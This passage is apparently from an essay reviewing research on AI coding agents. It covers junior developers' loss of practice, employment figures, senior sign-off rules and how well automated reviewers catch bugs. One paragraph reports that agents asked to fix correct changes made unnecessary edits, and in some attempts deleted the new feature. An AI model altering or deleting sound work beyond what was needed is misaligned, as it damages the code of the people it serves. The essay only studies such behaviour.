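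Interviews are useful for showing how juniors could lose practice, but Yu and Moon acknowledge that interviewing 14 people recruited through personal and professional contacts can't show how often this happens. The claim about workplaces is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The students could describe only their courses and, in one case, an internship, so the evidence that companies have stopped giving juniors this work comes from six seniors, one of whom disagreed. Nobody tested whether the students were worse at finding faults than earlier graduates.

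### Juniors who already have jobs

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang watched ten engineers with a year or less of full-time experience debug an unfamiliar website. The engineers had 30 minutes and could use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The site contained three bugs, which caused it to hang without showing an error. Five engineers fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none.

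The researchers conclude that in unfamiliar code, juniors swing between relying on the agent too much and avoiding it. The two juniors with the poorest results, who both knew little about React, which the site was built with, are examples of each. One relied heavily on the agent, compared the experience to "free-falling" and fixed one bug. A senior who later read the prompts saw a "prompting spiral" in which the junior kept asking for fixes without reading the answers. The other junior mostly asked conceptual questions, fixed no bugs and thought afterwards that they should have used the agent more.

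Much of the difference comes from comparing different people, but time pressure also changed how some juniors worked. Two who preferred to ask questions switched to letting the agent edit the code, and several said they wouldn't have used AI if they had had much more time. An employer's deadlines can therefore affect how much juniors learn.

The seniors in the study described a steadier approach to unfamiliar code. They said they ask the agent for an overview, the pros and cons of a design, or the path data takes through the program. But they didn't attempt the debugging task, so the study compares what juniors did with what seniors said they do. Some juniors also knew React well and handled the agent confidently, so inexperience with the tool may explain as much as inexperience in the profession.

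After the task, six of the ten juniors rated their ability to code without AI lower than before, and the average fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5. A half-hour task can't have damaged anyone's skill that much, so they probably noticed a gap that was already there. Four juniors rated their ability to evaluate AI output higher than before, three rated it lower, and three rated it the same.

Juniors also learn by asking questions, and they may be asking people fewer of them. One junior said their seniors were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. Another said their mentor told them to take any further questions to ChatGPT once the mentorship ended. A senior at Anthropic said junior colleagues come to them less often. ChatGPT can explain what React does, but as one junior pointed out, it can't give the reason for a decision if nobody has written it down. Reviewers often need to know such reasons.

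Some of the people Feng, Yun and Wang interviewed thought AI would help juniors grow. One junior said that finishing tasks sooner let them work on more things, and two others used the extra time to discuss design with colleagues. A senior with 25 years' experience liked the idea of juniors making messes faster, because people learn from making them. But juniors learn from a mess only if they find out what went wrong, and they may not find out if they have the agent clean it up.

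The Anthropic staff who feared losing the skills to supervise Claude already had those skills. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." In the August 2025 survey, 55% used Claude every day for debugging, the skill on which AI users fell furthest behind in Shen and Tamkin's trial. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they were still checking most of what Claude did. The survey relied on self-reports from staff at the company that makes Claude, and agents have become much more capable since. Their fears are a reason to test supervision skills over several years, which the survey did not do.

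### What employment figures add

Junior developers can't learn on the job if they aren't hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

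The 19% is relative to employment in the less exposed group, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. If employment in both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. If the less exposed group grew to 125, the exposed group would be at about 101, slightly above where it started. The figure also covers exposed occupations in general, including customer service, so it isn't an estimate for programmers.

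Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first results came out in August 2025. The timing gives this explanation some support. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the US and the UK beginning in 2022. Yu and Moon point out that conditions for these workers started to worsen early that year, months before ChatGPT's release in November.

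On the other side, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in an earlier edition of the paper, found a 16% relative decline after accounting for shocks to individual companies, so companies that cut all kinds of staff because borrowing had become expensive shouldn't have produced the gap. The pattern also remained when the researchers left out technology companies and occupations that people can do remotely. That counts against the possibility that managers were avoiding beginners they couldn't supervise in person. The declines were concentrated where AI tends to replace work instead of helping people do it. The gap has kept widening since August 2025, which is hard to explain by a single shock in 2022. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but how much remains in dispute.

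Even if AI caused the whole gap, job counts wouldn't show how well juniors can review code. One company might hire fewer juniors and train each of them carefully, while another keeps hiring as before and has its juniors approve agents' work without understanding it. The second company would look better in the payroll data. Companies may also have become choosier, in which case the average new hire could be more skilled than before. A long decline in hiring would still matter for the practice view, because fewer people would start working toward senior roles, however much each of them learned.

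### Evidence that developers still put in the effort

Records of developers who already have jobs are more reassuring. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after they began using agents, and compared them with 228 developers from repositories with no agent activity. The agent users' own coding effort stayed stable, which suggests they had not started leaving everything to the agent. Their testing habits improved somewhat, and their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

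Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same thing happened in the comparison repositories, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development, not to the adoption of agents. The comparison is useful because a study that looked only at people who use agents would have attributed the whole change to the agents.

The comparison doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Developers in repositories with no agent activity may still use chat assistants or autocomplete, and those tools could have contributed to the wider change. The longer descriptions are also hard to interpret, because an agent can write one in seconds. An average over 669 developers could hide a different pattern among the least experienced, and people who never got a first job don't appear in such records. Whatever the cause, more permissive reviews are bad for juniors, who depend on other people's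 comments to learn what they did wrong.

Agents may even move developers up to more demanding work. *More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) tracked 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around the launch of Copilot's coding agent in May 2025. Those who delegated to the agent did more exploratory work without doing less routine work, and they took on higher-level roles in their projects. A junior could therefore start making decisions and overseeing others' work earlier, but could also become responsible for decisions they aren't ready to make. The study's data on roles don't show how well people perform them, and the job figures don't show how well juniors review.

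### Senior approval and its costs

When juniors can't yet check an agent's work, the simplest solution for an employer is to have a senior check it too. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company would do this. Under the reported plan, which Rogelberg (2026) describes in the Fortune article *‘Proceed with caution’*, senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers.

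Amazon denies having such a rule. It told Fortune that these engineers don't need senior approval, and its own statement calls reports of new approval requirements false. The company says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon may have considered the rule without adopting it, so the rule isn't confirmed company policy. Amazon does confirm a different safeguard, which it added after an earlier disruption to its cloud business. GeekWire reports that the company made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems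 that customers use.

A senior approval rule would give juniors' changes a second reader, but it would take more of the seniors' time as agents produce more code. If a team has two seniors and six juniors, each junior submits one change a day, and each review takes 20 minutes, then each senior spends an hour a day on reviews. If agents let each junior submit three changes a day, that becomes three hours, or six for the remaining senior if one leaves. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, though many of them were in middle management. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company for 28 months, until AI tools were writing most of their code.

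Juniors would learn from the rule only if the senior explained the decision. A senior with six hours of reviews to do will probably approve a change or fix it without comment, so the junior learns nothing. The rule could even make juniors less careful, because somebody else is responsible for catching their mistakes. One senior in *From Junior to Senior* said that juniors already don't think through what their code might do, so a senior inevitably has to.

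### Ways to make review teach

Feng, Yun and Wang propose reviewing the junior's prompts together with the code. The junior records and justifies the most important prompts, and the senior checks the reasoning as well as the result. Five seniors who tried reading juniors' prompts could see problems they would have missed from the code alone, such as the prompting spiral. One senior also teaches by asking juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to see next. Asking for a prediction suits agent-written code because it gives the junior something to compare the result with. But reading prompts takes more of a senior's time, and the researchers didn't test whether juniors improved.

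Teams can also reserve some small tasks for juniors even when an agent could do them faster. A senior interviewed by Yu and Moon described how her team does this with newcomers. The first task might be to add a missing period to a live product, submit the change, get a review and release it. Later tasks are larger, and eventually newcomers have to find a problem themselves and solve it. The team doesn't explain how to do any of this, because it wants people to learn by doing. The first task takes a senior a few minutes. The later ones slow the team down more, since an agent might have finished them the same day.

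Yu and Moon compare this to industries that deliberately protect practice. US aviation regulators urge airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and nuclear plant operators must train regularly in simulators. Those programs maintain skills people already have, but junior developers still have to acquire theirs, which probably takes more time and correction.

A less time-consuming method might be to have juniors review an agent's change first, writing down whether they would approve it and why before they see what the senior thinks. The senior has to review the change anyway, so this adds only the few minutes they spend comparing notes. The University of Manchester trains juniors in a similar way. Reviewing first would also give juniors practice on changes that are sound, which the classroom exercises mostly lacked.

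The weakness of this method is that the senior can be wrong. In the review experiments, people with many years of experience missed many faults, and a junior who learns from such a senior may learn to miss the same ones. Teams could avoid this by using old changes that later caused a bug, mixed with others that have run for years without trouble. The junior could then check their review against what actually happened.

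## Whether automated review makes human reading skill unnecessary

In some recent tests, automated reviewers found most of the known bugs in a set of changes, including many that human reviewers had missed. This supports Monperrus's view that agents can do much of the reviewing. But automated reviewers also approve many faulty changes and object to some sound ones, so people who work with them still need to read code well, at least where mistakes would have serious consequences.

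### How many faults automated reviewers find

Figures for automated reviewers go out of date quickly. In early 2025, Amro and Alalfi tested a preview of GitHub's automated reviewer on seven sets of code with known vulnerabilities (*GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, 2025). It made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style.

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports a research group's own tests of AI models on 56 vulnerabilities in code that ChatGPT had written for real developers. In October 2024, GPT-4o detected and repaired about half of them. By September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 detected and repaired about 75–80%. The group had found the vulnerabilities with automatic scanners, so the tests leave out any that scanners can't detect.

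Models can also detect many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) tested whether five models could find security flaws in programs they had written themselves. An automated prover had already found an input that would trigger a vulnerability in each of the 89 programs. The models flagged 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18 and Mistral Large all 17 of its own, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 in between. The test included no secure programs, so it didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the analysis tool they used.

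A measure called F1 takes false alarms into account. It combines recall, the share of real bugs found, with precision, the share of reports that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*BUGSCOPE* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 33 real bugs to compare the researchers' own system with general coding tools. The scoring penalizes both missed bugs and false reports, so a tool that finds every bug but is right in only one report out of ten scores 0.18. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, scored 0.51, and Cursor's BugBot scored 0.43. BugScope, running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.87. The researchers were promoting their own system, which also learns from an example of each kind of bug before it searches, whereas a reviewer at work usually doesn't know what kind of bug to expect.

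The largest of the late-2026 tests is Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 open-source changes that had each introduced a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in, and the other half came to light later. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5, tested in July 2026, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released in February. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers for Opus 5:

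| | Opus 5 found the bug | Opus 5 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers found it | 398 | 102 |
| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 |

Among the 321 bugs, the agent found nearly two-thirds of those that people had missed, which is good evidence for the automation view. The table can't show whether people or agents find more bugs overall, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

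Other results are less favorable to automated review. Yang and colleagues found that agents' detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's private code. In *CR-Bench-v2*, a November 2026 benchmark by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, the strongest review agents detected only about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%.

Most of these tests used human-written code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead used 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes at its high effort setting, and none of the other settings or smaller models did better.

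Across all three models and three effort settings, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 faulty changes (41%) and 27 of 315 sound ones (9%). That gives a d′ of about 1.15 and a criterion c of about 0.8, so they had some ability to tell faulty changes from sound ones but approved too readily.

### What is left for people

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain a fault. An automated reviewer finds 79 of the faults and wrongly flags 81 of the 900 sound changes.

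| | Changes | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 79 | 81 |
| Not flagged | 840 | 21 | 819 |

About half of the warnings are false alarms, so a person has to judge each one. If that person dismisses one in five of the correct warnings, about 16 faults get through even though the tool flagged them.

The person must also look for the 21 faults the tool did not flag, which are in only one of every 40 unflagged changes. Someone who finds nothing wrong in dozens of changes may stop reading carefully. If they find only 4 of the 21, 33 faults reach users in total. If the team had instead acted on every warning, it would have carried out 81 unnecessary investigations but let only 21 faults through, so a weak reviewer can make the result worse than relying on the tool alone.

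The faults that automated review misses are often hard to find. Yang and colleagues found that agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, eight models reviewed 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The models found about 70% of the vulnerabilities involving one file but under 40% of those involving five or more.

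Bugs that are hard for a model to find may still be easy for a person who knows the project. Human reviewers had caught 102 of the bugs that Opus 5 missed. People can also run the program. The agents could do this too, but they ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

Some warnings are only partly right, and developers need skill to use them. In 68% of the misses in the vulnerability benchmark, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that the program would later release. Four of the eight models instead reported a leak, which is memory that the program never releases. An experienced developer might start from that warning and find the real flaw, while a novice might fix the supposed leak and approve the change.

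False alarms also depend on what people ask agents to do. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports that agents were asked to review and fix five correct code changes, with 25 attempts per model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made unnecessary edits every time, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 64% of attempts. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other five attempts. The request to fix something probably encouraged this, because the same agents left every change alone when a separate checker reported no problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that older models also often rejected correct code, especially when given more elaborate instructions.

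### Mistakes that the writer and reviewer share

A second check is most useful when the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the writer's. Suppose an agent introduces a fault in 10% of its changes and a reviewing model misses 20% of faults. If these errors are independent, 2% of all changes contain a fault that gets through. But if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the writer, it might miss 60% of the writer's faults, letting 6% through. For example, a model could write a function that calculates the number of pages by dividing the record count by the page size without rounding up, then approve it because it makes the same error when reviewing.

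Monperrus proposes having several independent agents review each change, but different models miss many of the same flaws. In the vulnerability benchmark, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each found 75–78% of the 265 flaws. If their misses were independent, there should be only three or four flaws that all three missed, but there were 27. Adding the other five models reduced this to 23.

The models may have missed the same flaws because they share misconceptions, because some flaws are hard for any reviewer, or because the grading was too strict. Whatever the reason, a team gains little from adding reviewers once the remaining flaws are ones they all miss.

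Even with better models, a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites research that tested more than 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike.

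Choosing a different model as the reviewer is not enough either. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them without running the code. The reviewer returned a final program, so the study tested whether it could fix errors as well as find them.

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
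|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 | 98 |

When Opus reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three that had failed but broke three that had worked. GPT-5.5 improved its own work but made Opus's worse, so the reviewer's ability mattered as well as its independence. A person choosing between the two models' versions would still need some way to tell which was right.

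### Could a novice with an automated reviewer match an expert?

None of these studies compares novices who use a current automated reviewer with experienced developers. There is some evidence that people can improve a model's review. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a model reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone. This doesn't show whether novices can do the same. Models' confident mistakes are a particular risk for less experienced developers, according to the 2025 study that ran the vulnerability tests.

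Comparing a novice who uses a review tool with an experienced developer who works alone could wrongly suggest that reading skill is unnecessary. If the tool finds 72 of 100 faults, a novice who accepts all its comments will also find 72 and may beat an experienced developer who finds 50, even though the novice added nothing to what the tool found.

A useful experiment would test novices and experienced developers, each with and without an automated review tool, and also test the tool alone. Researchers would need to include faults that the tool finds, faults that it misses, and sound changes that it wrongly flags, and report results for each separately. Experience would matter much less if novices with the tool did as well as experienced developers with the tool, even where the tool was wrong. If novices did as well only where it was right, their success would depend on the tool.

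### A change can be correct but unwanted

Deciding whether code works is different from deciding whether it does what someone wanted. In 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong in the Django test by Shen and colleagues, the stricter tests checked behavior that the original request may not have required, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a related problem in very small experiments. In one, a function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five AI reviews raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct. The reviewers had no independent statement of which method the function should use.

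Pereira and colleagues also point out that review depends on what the author intended and on design decisions about which experts disagree. The paging function could count pages perfectly and still be unwanted because the team plans to replace pages with continuous scrolling. A product manager can decide whether the function is wanted without reading code. But an agent may make choices that nobody asked for and don't show on the screen, such as keeping a copy of every customer record. Someone has to notice such a choice before the team can decide whether to keep it.

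### Comparing agents with actual reviewers

Supporters of the automation view can reply that people also miss faults, so it makes little sense to reject agents for failing to match an ideal reviewer. This reply is strong because most people missed most of the flaws in the vacation and password experiments when nobody mentioned security, and Opus 5 found many bugs that working reviewers had missed.

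But a team that already uses an agent has to decide whether adding a human reviewer is worth the time. In the earlier example, where each escaped defect takes 20 hours of work, a half-hour review saves at least as much time as it takes if people catch something the agents missed in at least one change out of 40. In the open-source test, people did so in about one change out of ten, but every change in that test contained a bug. If only one change in ten contains a bug, people would catch something extra in about one change out of 100. The review would then take more time than it saved, as Monperrus argues for routine changes.

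If an escaped defect leads to 100 hours of work instead, the same review is worth doing. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that agents can work without human review only on narrow changes where mistakes have minor consequences. Human review may also add more in private codebases, where agents missed more bugs. These estimates depend on human reviewers being as capable as those who caught the 102 bugs. A company whose staff can't read code well would get less from human review, even for the changes where it matters most.
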